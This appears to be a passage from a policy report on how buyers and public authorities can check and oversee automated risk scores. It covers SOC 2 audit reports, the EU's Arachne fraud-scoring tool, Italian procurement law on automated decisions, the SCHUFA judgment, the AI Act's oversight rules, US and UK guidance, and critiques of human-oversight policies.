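A buyer can start by comparing the scope that management claims in parts 2 and 3 with the tests in part 4. DeepDelver alleges that every Type II report signed by Accorp claimed to cover all five areas of the AICPA criteria, while the tests covered only security. If so, a buyer who needed assurance about privacy could have seen that the auditor had not tested it. The buyer should also check that the report covers the product it intends to buy, since the supplier may have left it out.

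The results in part 4 deserve the most attention. A useful test describes what the auditor examined and gives a result that answers the question the control raises. The result for the insurance control does not answer that question, and a buyer can see this without technical knowledge. When a report states that a control could not be tested because no customer had left, the buyer can ask the supplier whether any customer left during the period. If one did, the result was wrong.

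The buyer can also ask for a few of the documents behind the report. The author's company had told customers that it had done a penetration test, but it had only run an automated scan. When customers asked for the test report or the latest risk assessment, the company could not answer honestly without risking the sale, and it lost several deals during these reviews. Such requests can expose false claims even when the buyer cannot judge the auditor's work.

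A public "trust page" is much weaker evidence. DeepDelver compared 322 pages on which Delve's SOC 2 clients advertised their security and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them, though this may only reflect a shared standard. The author's company could publish its page, with every control apparently in place, before it had done any work, so such a page is not evidence that a company did the work.

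A buyer can check the auditor in a few minutes. SOC 2 Auditors, an anonymous website, recommends confirming that the firm has an active state CPA licence and takes part in peer review. The same site's *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?* warns that enrolment alone is not enough, because a firm can receive "Pass", "Pass with Deficiency" or "Fail", and a deficiency in SOC work matters more than one in training records. The buyer should also check that the licence number in the opinion belongs to the firm on the cover. In one leaked draft, it belonged to a different audit firm.

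A licence and a "Pass" do not prove that the firm tested this supplier. For an important supplier, the buyer can ask for a call with the auditor and choose two controls to discuss, such as backups and the removal of former employees' access. The auditor may be unable to share confidential working papers, but should be able to explain how the firm chose its sample and what it did when evidence was missing.

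The law firm Jackson Lewis, in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, adds questions about when the auditor ran the tests and what has changed since. A supplier that switched cloud providers two months after the audit period ended may have a truthful report about systems it no longer uses. The firm suggests matching the amount of checking to the supplier's risk, which depends partly on how much data the supplier handles and how sensitive that data is.

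Jackson Lewis also suggests being suspicious if dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. A large buyer can make a similar check in its own files. If 20 of its suppliers used the same auditor, it can compare the lists of tests in their reports. Shared descriptions of common controls are normal, but the samples and results should differ between a company with ten employees and one with a thousand. If they don't, the buyer should ask the auditor for an explanation before it relies on any of the 20 reports.

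## Arachne risk scores in EU spending

An authority that distributes EU money may have tens of thousands of projects to check. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, built Arachne to help national authorities decide what to check. It scores projects, contracts and companies for the risk of fraud, conflicts of interest and other irregularities, meaning breaches of the rules that cost or could cost the EU money. Arachne does not assess cybersecurity, but its use shows how officials cope when they have far more scores than they can review.

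The Commission replaced the original tool with Arachne+ between April and June 2026. The evidence on how officials use the scores comes from the original version.

### From company records to a score

National authorities upload data about each project, such as who receives the money, which contractors do the work and how much they charge. Smets (2024), in *Arachne Introduction and demo*, counts 106 possible data fields, only 15 of which are mandatory.

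Arachne adds information from two commercial databases. Orbis covers the owners and managers of about 450 million companies, but has financial data for only about 41 million of them. WorldCompliance has more than 2.5 million profiles of people in prominent public posts, and of people and companies that are on sanctions or enforcement lists or that news reports link to illegal activity.

The tool then checks whether a person or company in a project is the same as one in these databases. According to the European Commission's *Guidance Note on the Use of Arachne* (2022), it compares names, VAT numbers, addresses and birth dates. If it finds no exact match for a name, it accepts a similar one, so that a typing error does not hide a connection. It never matches two people whose recorded birth dates differ. If a birth date is missing, this safeguard does not apply, and a director with a common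 name could be mistaken for someone on a sanctions list.

Arachne had 107 risk indicators in seven categories:

| Category | Indicators | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 6 | Few of the bids received were valid |
| Contract management | 11 | The contract is large compared with the contractor's turnover |
| Eligibility | 9 | Payments fall outside the permitted period |
| Performance | 18 | A road costs a lot per kilometre |
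| Concentration | 15 | One contractor works on many projects for the same beneficiary |
| Reasonability | 15 | Administration takes a large share of the cost |
| Reputation and fraud | 33 | The beneficiary and its contractor have links |

Each indicator has a maximum number of points. Most categories use only their three, five or ten worst indicators:

Category score = points on the worst indicators ÷ maximum points for those indicators × 50

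The overall score is the average of the category scores, so it also runs from 0 to 50.

A serious warning can almost disappear in these averages. Suppose the same person owns the beneficiary and its contractor, so the project gets 20 out of 20 on that indicator, while the other nine indicators in the category score 2 out of 10 each. The category score is then 38 ÷ 110 × 50, or about 17 out of 50.

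Missing data can also lower a score. In the procurement category, Arachne always divides the points by 30. If an authority has supplied enough data for only one indicator and the project gets 10 out of 10 on it, the category score is only about 17. Drata's supplier ratings had a similar weakness, since a supplier could improve its rating by providing less evidence.

### What an official does with a high score

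The European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* says of Arachne+, "There is no automatic decision". In the 2022 guidance for the original tool, Commission staff likewise told authorities not to use scores to exclude projects or beneficiaries automatically, and explained that a high score does not prevent them from signing a contract. The Commission never formally endorsed that guidance.

Suppose a regional office is about to pay a company for a new school, and Arachne shows a red flag because several other companies in the project have the same address. The official first checks the match by opening the details behind the indicator and comparing the names and addresses with the company register. Smets's slide describes this step as "First action: verify the identified risk!" If the match is wrong, the official should report the error so that it doesn't affect other projects.

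If the match is right, the official examines the file. The address may belong to an office building with hundreds of tenants, or the companies may exist only on paper to hide who owns them. The official can find out what each company does in the project and ask the beneficiary for an explanation. For a double-funding flag, the official has to compare the invoices charged to each fund, because EU rules allow two funds to support the same project but not to pay the same costs.

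A single project can have many flags. The European Commission recommends checking high scores on "key" indicators, such as links between a beneficiary and its contractor. It also recommends a close check if four or more secondary indicators, such as a newly created company, are red. According to Smets, authorities need to deal only with the flags covered by their own anti-fraud strategy. This saves time, but an authority that leaves an important indicator out of its strategy will ignore real warnings.

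The official then records the result. Arachne can export a report on the project and its score history, and a dated copy is useful because the tool recalculates scores every week. The official should also note why the flag was right or wrong, since the exported report shows only what Arachne calculated.

Finally, the official decides whether the project needs further controls, such as asking for more documents, visiting the site before payment or referring the case to investigators. If the evidence explains the flag, the official can approve the payment despite the high score.

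### How authorities used the tool

The European Court of Auditors (2026), the EU's external auditor, examined protection against fraud in the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. It surveyed the national bodies that run or audit the spending. Of the 86 that replied, 65% used Arachne, 16% used other national tools and 19% used no data-mining tool.

These percentages count a body that opens Arachne once a year the same as one that uses it for every project. The auditors' visits to three countries show how much this matters:

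| | Denmark | Italy | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used Arachne | Only the audit body, where two people had access | The bodies running projects and the audit body | The bodies running projects |
| When they used it | Once a year, to select projects scoring above 40 | During fraud checks, with results on checklists | Recommended only if there were already signs of fraud |
| Projects uploaded by May 2025 | 82,000 | More than 275,000 | Almost 8,000 |
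| Did the country know what share it had uploaded? | No | Yes, 97% | No |

The auditors concluded that only Italy made full use of Arachne. Romanian officials consulted it only when they already suspected a project, which largely defeated its purpose of finding suspicious projects. One of the two Romanian bodies the auditors examined had set its own rules for when to use Arachne from the start, while the other did so only after the audit.

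In Spain, the bodies running projects used a national tool called Minerva instead. The auditors did not consider it an adequate substitute because it was designed to find conflicts of interest, which are only one type of fraud risk.

In farm spending, too, some countries supply data without using the scores. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on ARACHNE* (2025) found that 11 of the 27 EU countries uploaded farm data and used the tool. Three more uploaded data but did not use the results. Seven had received only introductory training, and the other six had asked for it.

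The Commission also surveyed the agencies that pay farmers and received 25 replies, some covering a whole country. In 15 of these, the agencies said they used Arachne, and in eight of the 15 they had made it compulsory in their own procedures. Most users were satisfied, but they wanted more complete data, more frequent updates and screens that were easier to understand.

Arachne's scores can be out of date because it takes up to a week to process new project data and updates the commercial databases only every three months. The Commission admits that the processing delay can hold up payments. A company added to a sanctions list just after a database update could go unflagged until the next one. An official about to approve a large payment should check the latest sanctions list directly.

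### False alerts and workload

Neither the farm report nor the Court of Auditors' report gives a rate of false alerts, so readers can't tell from them whether most high scores point to real problems. The Court's audit covered how countries used Arachne, but not how effective it was.

The closest figure is that one third of the farm agencies using Arachne, or about five, had found irregularities and fraud with information from it. This shows that the tool can help, but not how efficiently, because an agency that found four irregularities after opening 20 files would count the same as one that found four after opening 2,000.

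The Brussels Times' *Report reveals €2.1 billion lost to irregularities in EU funds, fraud fell* gives 13,010 reported irregularities for 2025, of which authorities classified 986 as fraudulent. These EU totals include cases found by any method, so they don't show how many Arachne helped to find. They also omit cases that went undetected or unreported. The European Court of Auditors' *Tackling fraud in EU cohesion spending* (2019) found that authorities reported too few of their fraud cases to the Commission.

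The evidence on workload also consists mostly of complaints rather than measurements of hours spent. The Commission concedes that the large number of indicators makes Arachne difficult to use without understanding it thoroughly. Half of the agencies that did not use it cited limited technical capacity as a reason.

A rough calculation shows why authorities limit how many projects they review. If 1% of Italy's 275,000 projects had a high score and each took two hours to review, the reviews would take 5,500 hours a year, or about three full-time officials. At 5%, they would take about 16 officials. The percentages and review time are assumptions, but they show how strongly the threshold for a high score affects the workload. An authority short of staff has a reason to set the threshold high, regardless of the risk.

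Arachne can also email users when a score changes in a way they have specified, so officials would not have to look up every project again. None of the three countries used this feature. The Danish officials did not know about it, and the Italians thought it was of limited use.

### Whether anyone examines the low scores

Denmark's procedure requires a demanding review of a project only if its overall score or its reputation and fraud score exceeds 40. The body running the project must then review every indicator and explain how it will reduce the risks.

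The European Commission's example in the 2022 guidance shows that such a threshold can miss warnings. The project has an overall score of 23 and a reputation and fraud score of 25, so the Danish rule would not select it. But its concentration score is 48 out of 50 because the beneficiary and contractors are involved in many other projects, a possible sign of double funding. One of its fraud indicators is also red because several companies share an address. An official who relied on the overall score would not review either warning.

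Projects with low Arachne scores may still undergo ordinary checks. The European Court of Auditors found that Italian and Romanian officials used procurement checklists that included fraud indicators, so they could still find signs of fraud in a low-scoring project. Danish officials checked projects before awarding grants and making payments, but they did not check for fraud indicators and had no compulsory procurement or on-site checks. A fraudulent Danish project with a low score could therefore have passed without anyone looking for signs of fraud.

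Some projects have no score at all because nobody uploaded them. Denmark and Romania did not know how many of their projects this affected.

None of these checks measures how many irregular projects Arachne rates as low risk. The Commission warns auditors that they cannot apply the error rate in high-scoring projects to the rest, because they did not choose the high-scoring projects at random. An authority would need to examine a random sample of low-scoring projects to estimate how many are irregular, as in the 500-supplier example.

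### Article 36 and the move to Arachne+

The 2024 Financial Regulation sets the rules for spending the EU budget. According to the European Commission, Article 36(6) provides for a single data-mining and risk-scoring tool for all EU funds. The original Arachne covered mainly funds that the Commission manages jointly with member states. Arachne+ will also cover money that the Commission spends itself or through partner organisations.

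Arachne+ has 78 indicators instead of 107, which should make it easier to use. The effect on false alerts depends on which indicators the Commission removed. Officials have been using the new tool since spring 2026, and the Commission plans to release the full version by the end of 2027.

| | Now | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data to Arachne+ | Voluntary | Compulsory for member states |
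| Using the scores | Voluntary | Voluntary unless the EU changes the rules |
| Automatic decisions | None | None |

The compulsory part applies to programmes in the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. It should mean fewer projects are missing, but a country could still upload all its data and never look at the scores, as three countries have already done with farm data.

The Commission must assess by the end of 2027 whether Arachne+ is ready, considering whether it works with other systems, whether its indicators are targeted and proportionate, how it uses artificial intelligence, and whether it complies with data protection law. The EU will then reconsider whether to make the tool compulsory. None of these criteria directly requires measuring false alerts or missed fraud, though the assessment of the indicators could include both. Requiring officials to consult the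 scores would also not ensure that they review them, as the US Air Force's missing price report showed.

### Safeguards for those who are scored

Companies and people may not know they have a score. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority, advised the Commission in its *Opinion on a notification for Prior Checking* (2014) to inform people individually where possible, because not everyone would read a notice on a website. According to Smets, national authorities must tell beneficiaries that they use Arachne. But a contractor's director is not necessarily a beneficiary and could easily remain unaware of the score.

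Under the original rules, people could ask to see and correct their data, but the Commission could delay access if access might help fraudsters evade detection. The delay lasted until auditors began auditing the project or decided not to. The Commission also refused to reveal the logic behind a person's result, although its staff published the scoring formulas in the 2022 guidance.

National officials could not change a score themselves, but they could add a comment and report a wrong name match to the company that processed the data. The correction applied only within Arachne, so the person affected still had to request a correction in the original database. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that allowing officials to report errors was not enough and recommended requiring them to do so.

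For Arachne+, the European Commission promises to process only necessary data, comply with the data protection regulation for EU institutions and involve the Supervisor. That regulation protects people, not companies as such, and other EU laws on automated decisions are also limited. The Commission's listed safeguards include no way for a company to contest its score before an authority acts on it. An authority can provide one by telling the company which flag caused concern and giving it a few days to send evidence, unless a warning would endanger a fraud investigation.

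## Laws that require a person to take the decision

Italy's procurement code (Legislative Decree 36/2023) gives companies more protection against automated scores than the Arachne+ safeguards do. Article 30 encourages public buyers to automate their work, including with AI, but requires that a person be able to overturn an automated decision.

### Three principles for automated tenders

ANAC's *Newsletter n. 7/2023* (2023), from Italy's anti-corruption authority, reproduces the article, which sets three principles for automated decisions. Suppose a city is buying data storage, and its software awards points for price and checks each bidder's certificates:

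| Principle | What Article 30 requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowability and comprehensibility | Every company can find out that an automated process affects it and receive meaningful information about the logic | A bidder learns the price formula and which certificates the software accepts |
| Non-exclusivity | The process includes a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision | An official can reinstate a bidder whose valid certificate the software rejected |
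| Non-discrimination | The buyer takes technical and organisational measures against discriminatory effects on companies | The city checks that the software does not reject equivalent foreign certificates |

Buyers must also ensure that the source code and documentation of their tools are available, arrange maintenance to correct errors, and publish a list of the tools they use.

A bidder can easily check a score calculated with a simple formula. If a city awards 30 × (lowest price ÷ bidder's price) points, the lowest bid of €100,000 gets 30 points and a bid of €120,000 gets 25. If the software misreads the second bid as €1,200,000, that bid gets only 2.5 points, and anyone with the bid and the formula can find the mistake. A language model's score of 18 out of 25 for a security plan is much harder to check, because the model's source code would not show why the score was 18 instead of 22.

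When Italy's new procurement code came out, buyers mostly used simple algorithms. The law firm Portolano Cavallo, in *Digitization in the new Public Procurement Code* (2023), quotes the code's introductory report, which describes most tender algorithms as automatic comparisons that do not learn from data. AlgorithmWatch reported in *Italy Introduces Entirely Automated Public Tenders* that nobody had yet automated a whole procurement. It expected the private companies that run the procurement platforms to determine how the algorithms work, which would make it harder for an official to explain or correct a result.

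The second principle, in Article 30, requires a human contribution "capable" of refuting the decision. This is weaker than it appears because the article does not specify when the person must step in, what evidence they must examine or how much time they must have. An official who could reject a score but never opens the file might seem to comply.

Galetta and D'Ancona's survey of Italian law on automated decisions, *Italy* (2026), suggests reading the principle as a duty to appoint an "algorithm manager" who can explain the system to competing bidders. They argue that an official who can explain a decision can also reasonably confirm or reject it. This would rule out officials who do not understand the tool at all, but an official who knows exactly how the software compares certificates may still not notice that it compared the wrong one.

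In a 2022 judgment, the regional administrative court in Naples wanted officials to be able to intervene at any time, talk to the person affected and check the data before the software processes it, according to *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (Benelli, 2025), a lawyer's collection of rulings. The court also expected the authority to keep testing and updating the algorithm.

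Galetta and D'Ancona report that Italy's data protection authority requires qualified staff to assess the overall position of each taxpayer selected by tax-check software before summoning them. The requirement specifies who does the review, what they examine and when. A procurement authority could write a similar rule for bids that its software flags for exclusion.

### From teachers' postings to public contracts

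The three principles come from disputes over software that assigned teachers to state schools. The regional administrative court for Lazio held that such software was incompatible with the legal protections for people affected by official decisions. In a September 2019 judgment, it reasoned that an algorithm could never guarantee those protections.

In April 2019, however, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted automated decisions in standardised procedures that use objectively verifiable data and leave no room for discretion (judgment 2270/2019). It also held that a court must be able to assess every part of the automated process. The Naples court later listed these parts as the construction of the algorithm and the entry, validity and management of the data.

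In judgment 8472/2019 of December 2019, the Council of State set out the three principles that Article 30 now contains. It based them largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In judgment 881/2020, it found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. This matters for tenders because a panel has discretion when it awards points for quality, but not when it applies a price formula.

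The GDPR protects people, not companies, but Article 30 of Italy's Public Contracts Code gives rights to every "economic operator", a term that includes companies. Companies bidding for public contracts in Italy therefore have a protection that Italian courts derived from the GDPR.

Another Italian law does the same for some compliance checks. Article 9 of Legislative Decree 103/2024, quoted by Benelli, requires inspection authorities other than tax inspectors to gradually automate their work. When they use technology to decide whether a company has met its obligations, they must follow the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The company can learn about the logic behind the result, give its opinion and contest the result, and a person must be able to refute it. If an inspectorate's software wrongly marked a factory as lacking a safety certificate, the factory could object and send the certificate.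 The decree covers public inspections, so it would not help a supplier that lost a private contract over a bad rating.

### Tools that only support the decision

Article 30 may not apply to advisory scores. In June 2025, the Council of State held in judgment 4857/2025 that the article's principles govern only decisions taken by an algorithm, not decisions that remain strictly with people who use an algorithm only for support. Benelli quotes the judgment as citing paragraph 2(a) of the article, but in the text ANAC published in 2023, that paragraph concerns source code and the principles are in paragraph 3.

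The distinction also affects what a losing bidder can see, because an authority that describes its tool as mere support has a better chance of keeping the source code secret. In the same judgment, the Council of State interpreted Article 30 as favouring access to source code over intellectual property when an algorithm takes the decision. But it warned that disclosing a supplier's code could destroy the software's commercial value without helping the bidder's case. Judgment 881/2020 had been less favourable to software companies, on the ground that those whose tools are used to exercise public power accept the need for transparency.

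Italy's 2025 law on AI, Law 132/2025, makes the problem worse. Its Article 14 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their work, and makes a person solely responsible for each decision. It also requires public bodies to make their use of AI traceable and to train their staff. These are useful duties, but an authority could combine the law with judgment 4857/2025 and argue as follows:

1. Law 132/2025 allows AI only as support.
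2. Article 30's principles do not apply to tools that only support a decision.
3. A bidder therefore cannot use Article 30 against any AI tool.

The first step is the weak one, because a law that limits AI to support does not prove that officials used it that way. The Council of State described decisions that remain "strictly" with people, and a panel that adopts every score without looking at the bids would not fit that description. In their survey, Galetta and D'Ancona define automated decisions more broadly, to include systems that are "decisive in the final human decision". But a court does not have to adopt that definition, because they wrote it for their own study.

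### What Italian courts do with a panel's scores

The best-known recent ruling on AI in an Italian tender, the Lazio court's judgment 4546/2025, concerned a bidder's proposed use of AI rather than software that scored bids. Genuessi (2025) analyses the judgment in *L'impiego dell'intelligenza artificiale nel giudizio di anomalia dell'offerta*. The contract was to clean health service buildings in Umbria. The winner, Dussmann, had offered to use AI in its work and received high scores for quality. Romeo Gestioni, which came third, argued that the panel had accepted Dussmann's claims about AI without investigating them. Its lawyers relied on answers from ChatGPT to show that Dussmann's plans were impossible.

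The court rejected the argument. It held that Romeo Gestioni was trying to replace the panel's judgement with its own, and that judges may interfere with a panel's scores only if the scores are clearly illogical, unreasonable or factually wrong. It also found that Dussmann had proposed a specific use of AI as statistical support, not the general use that the lawyers had asked ChatGPT about.

Italian judges therefore defer to a panel's scores but can examine every part of an automated decision. This gives an authority another reason to present a machine's score as the panel's own. If it succeeded, judges might defer to a judgement that no person had made. A bidder could challenge this by asking for the panel's working notes and the software's output. If the scores in both match for every bid and the notes give no separate reasons, the claim that the panel decided is much less convincing.

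Judgment 4929/2025 of the Council of State may help a bidder obtain those documents. The court held that an authority cannot refuse access to administrative documents on the ground that a fully automated algorithm makes the information hard to retrieve or understand.

Genuessi treats the use of AI to evaluate bids as a challenge for the near future, and the newest official templates do not address it yet. ANAC's *Delibera n. 148 del 1° aprile 2026* (2026) revised the model tender notice for services and supplies to take account of Law 132/2025 and the EU's AI Act. According to *Uso AI nelle gare* (2026), from the Ordine degli Ingegneri di Bergamo, a professional body for engineers, this notice and the one for architecture and engineering services for the first time include rules on declaring AI. These rules concern the AI that bidders use, so an authority that wants to score bids with software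 has to write its own review procedure.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice has been less willing to accept that a score is only advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely advised the bank, which took the decision.

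In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person would have to ask the bank how the score was calculated, which only SCHUFA, the agency that produced it, knew.

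The same reasoning fits supplier ratings well. A rating firm calculates a grade, and a buyer who does not know the full method refuses the supplier because of the grade. If 98 of 100 suppliers with an F lose the contract, the buyer clearly relies strongly on the grade. The Court's test concerns reliance rather than accuracy, so the result is the same even if the F suppliers really were insecure.

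Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A company cannot normally use these rights because they belong to a "data subject", meaning an identifiable natural person, and the regulation does not protect data about companies as such.

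Under Article 22, a freelance programmer who trades under her own name might be able to challenge an automated rejection, but a company with three employees could not. A director might have a claim if a tool scored them personally, for example by matching their name to a sanctions list. But they would have to show that the decision significantly affected them, and losing a contract primarily affects the company.

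In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to make it clearer when companies and authorities may automate decisions about people. One change would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal and left Article 22 unchanged. Whether the rewrite is adopted matters little for supplier scores, because the article would still protect only people.

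### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Benelli quotes it, the article expects the overseers to be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
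- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

The law requires these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be aware of the bias and doesn't require evidence that they catch errors. The experiments described earlier suggest that awareness helps but that many errors remain.

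Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This requirement is close to this report's definition of human review but does not mention time. A buyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the work.

Most supplier scores fall outside these rules. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and public procurement is not one of them. The table shows the closest entries.

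| Entry in Annex III | Why a supplier score usually falls outside it | A case that might fall within it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing creditworthiness | The entry covers people, not companies | A tool rates a sole trader's personal credit |
| Safety of critical infrastructure | A score informs a purchase and does not operate the infrastructure | An AI component cuts off equipment automatically to keep a power grid safe |
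| Managing workers | The entry covers employees, not the company that employs them | A compliance tool rates each employee's behaviour to help managers evaluate staff |

The third case could easily surprise a buyer. A tool that grades a supplier's staff training is probably not high-risk, but it may become high-risk if the supplier's managers use it to rank employees by how often they click on fake phishing emails.

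The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output. Scoring software that only applies rules written by people, such as a price formula or a list of required computer settings, would normally fall outside that definition. Article 30 of the Italian code, by contrast, covers automation of any kind.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A buyer can still copy the wording of Article 26 into its own procedures or contracts, and probably has to if it wants that standard to apply to supplier scores.

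### US memoranda and UK guidance

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, replaced memoranda from the Biden administration with M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. The UK's main documents are a procurement policy note, PPN 017, and the government's *AI Playbook*, both from 2025.

| Document | Whom it binds | What triggers human oversight | Does supplier scoring qualify? |
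|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, but not for national security systems | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights, safety or certain other interests | Possibly |
| M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | Buying AI that will have a high-impact use | Only if the agency buys a high-impact scoring tool |
| PPN 017 | UK central government bodies | Nothing specific, since it mainly concerns suppliers' use of AI | No |
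| *AI Playbook* | Nobody by law, but it guides the whole UK government | Any use of AI, with human control "at the right stages" | Yes |

M-25-21 comes closest to a binding duty to review supplier scores. Its definition of high-impact AI refers to effects on an "individual or entity", so effects on companies can count. Losing a contract is not clearly one of the listed effects, which include effects on access to government programmes and critical services. But the list also covers effects on information that the government has marked as sensitive. An agency that used AI to decide which contractors were secure enough to hold such information would have a strong reason to treat the tool as high-impact.

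The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The provision for human review and appeals refers to affected individuals, so a company might benefit from the oversight without having a right to appeal.

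As under SCHUFA, the "principal basis" test depends largely on how far officials rely on the score. An agency could avoid the test by calling the score one factor among many, even if its officials always follow the score. In US defence contracting, by contrast, officers must consider supplier risk assessments whether or not anyone classes the software as high-impact AI.

In December 2025, memorandum M-26-04 added requirements on truthfulness and political neutrality for agencies that buy language models. These requirements do not cover supplier scores. The White House has already replaced the whole set of memoranda once, so an agency should check for later ones before relying on any of them.

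The UK documents leave more to the buyer. PPN 017 suggests questions that a buyer can ask about AI in a bid, but the answers are for information only and are not scored. The *AI Playbook* would cover software that evaluates the same bids. A department that ignored it would find its procedure harder to defend, but a supplier could not sue simply because an official did not follow it. The UK has also replaced its version of Article 22 with a rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which likewise protects only individuals. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to defend a decision that someone approved with a click but did not review.

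### Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules rely on a person being able to catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green disputes that people can do this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three main approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, preserving human discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement.

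The first of Green's two criticisms is that people cannot reliably perform the role these policies give them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, they override good advice as well as bad, and explanations of the algorithm's output do little to help.

The policies can also do harm even if officials follow them. An authority may adopt a faulty tool that it would otherwise have rejected, because an official is supposed to check the results. If something goes wrong, the public may blame that official instead of the managers who chose the tool or the company that built it. The official in charge of a platform's scores could be in this position. Article 30 would make that official responsible for correcting a score, but the platform's owner might be the only one who knew how to find the error.

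Green proposes moving the burden from the individual official to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The agency could then adopt the algorithm only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification.

Suppose an authority tests a tool on 200 past supplier files, 40 of them from deficient suppliers. On its own, the tool passes 10 of the 40 deficient suppliers. Officials who review its results correct one of these mistakes, so nine deficient suppliers still pass. Under Green's proposal, the authority could not cite this review as its safeguard. It would have to improve the review, find another safeguard or give up the tool. Under Article 30, the same review might be enough, because an official was capable of refuting each score.

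In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept much of the evidence but give the human reviewer a larger role. They point out that, besides correcting errors, a person can give reasons, take responsibility or treat those affected with respect. A supplier given a wrong grade needs somebody who will read its evidence, even if that person would never have found the mistake alone. This is a good argument for appeals, but appeals do little about false passes.

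In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux also assumes that human overseers are fallible, and proposes designing institutions to allow for this. His principles include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. A buyer could apply them by rotating reviewers and having two people decide on exclusions. Unlike Green's proposal, his approach does not depend on proving beforehand that one official can do the job, but it needs more staff.

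Green's first criticism may also be weaker for security scores that officials can check against present facts than for the predictions that many experiments use. His second criticism still applies, because officials may not have time to check them.

The practical objection to Green's remedy is the cost of approving every tool. AlgorithmWatch counted 3,700 Italian authorities that can issue tenders above €500,000 and another 8,000 that depend on them. Few small towns could test a scoring tool properly, let alone hold a public review of it. But AlgorithmWatch also counted only 46 certified procurement platforms, so Italy could require the evidence once for each platform, as a condition of certification. Local authorities would then need to check only that their staff followed the tested procedure.

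An adviser to ANAC told AlgorithmWatch that a technical commission would assess whether proposed tools were fit for purpose, "as provided for in the AI Act". This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but without the public approval. The Act does not class ordinary tender scoring as high-risk, so Italy would probably have to create the duty itself. The commission would also need to test officials using the software, since a tool that works well in a laboratory can still mislead the people who use it.
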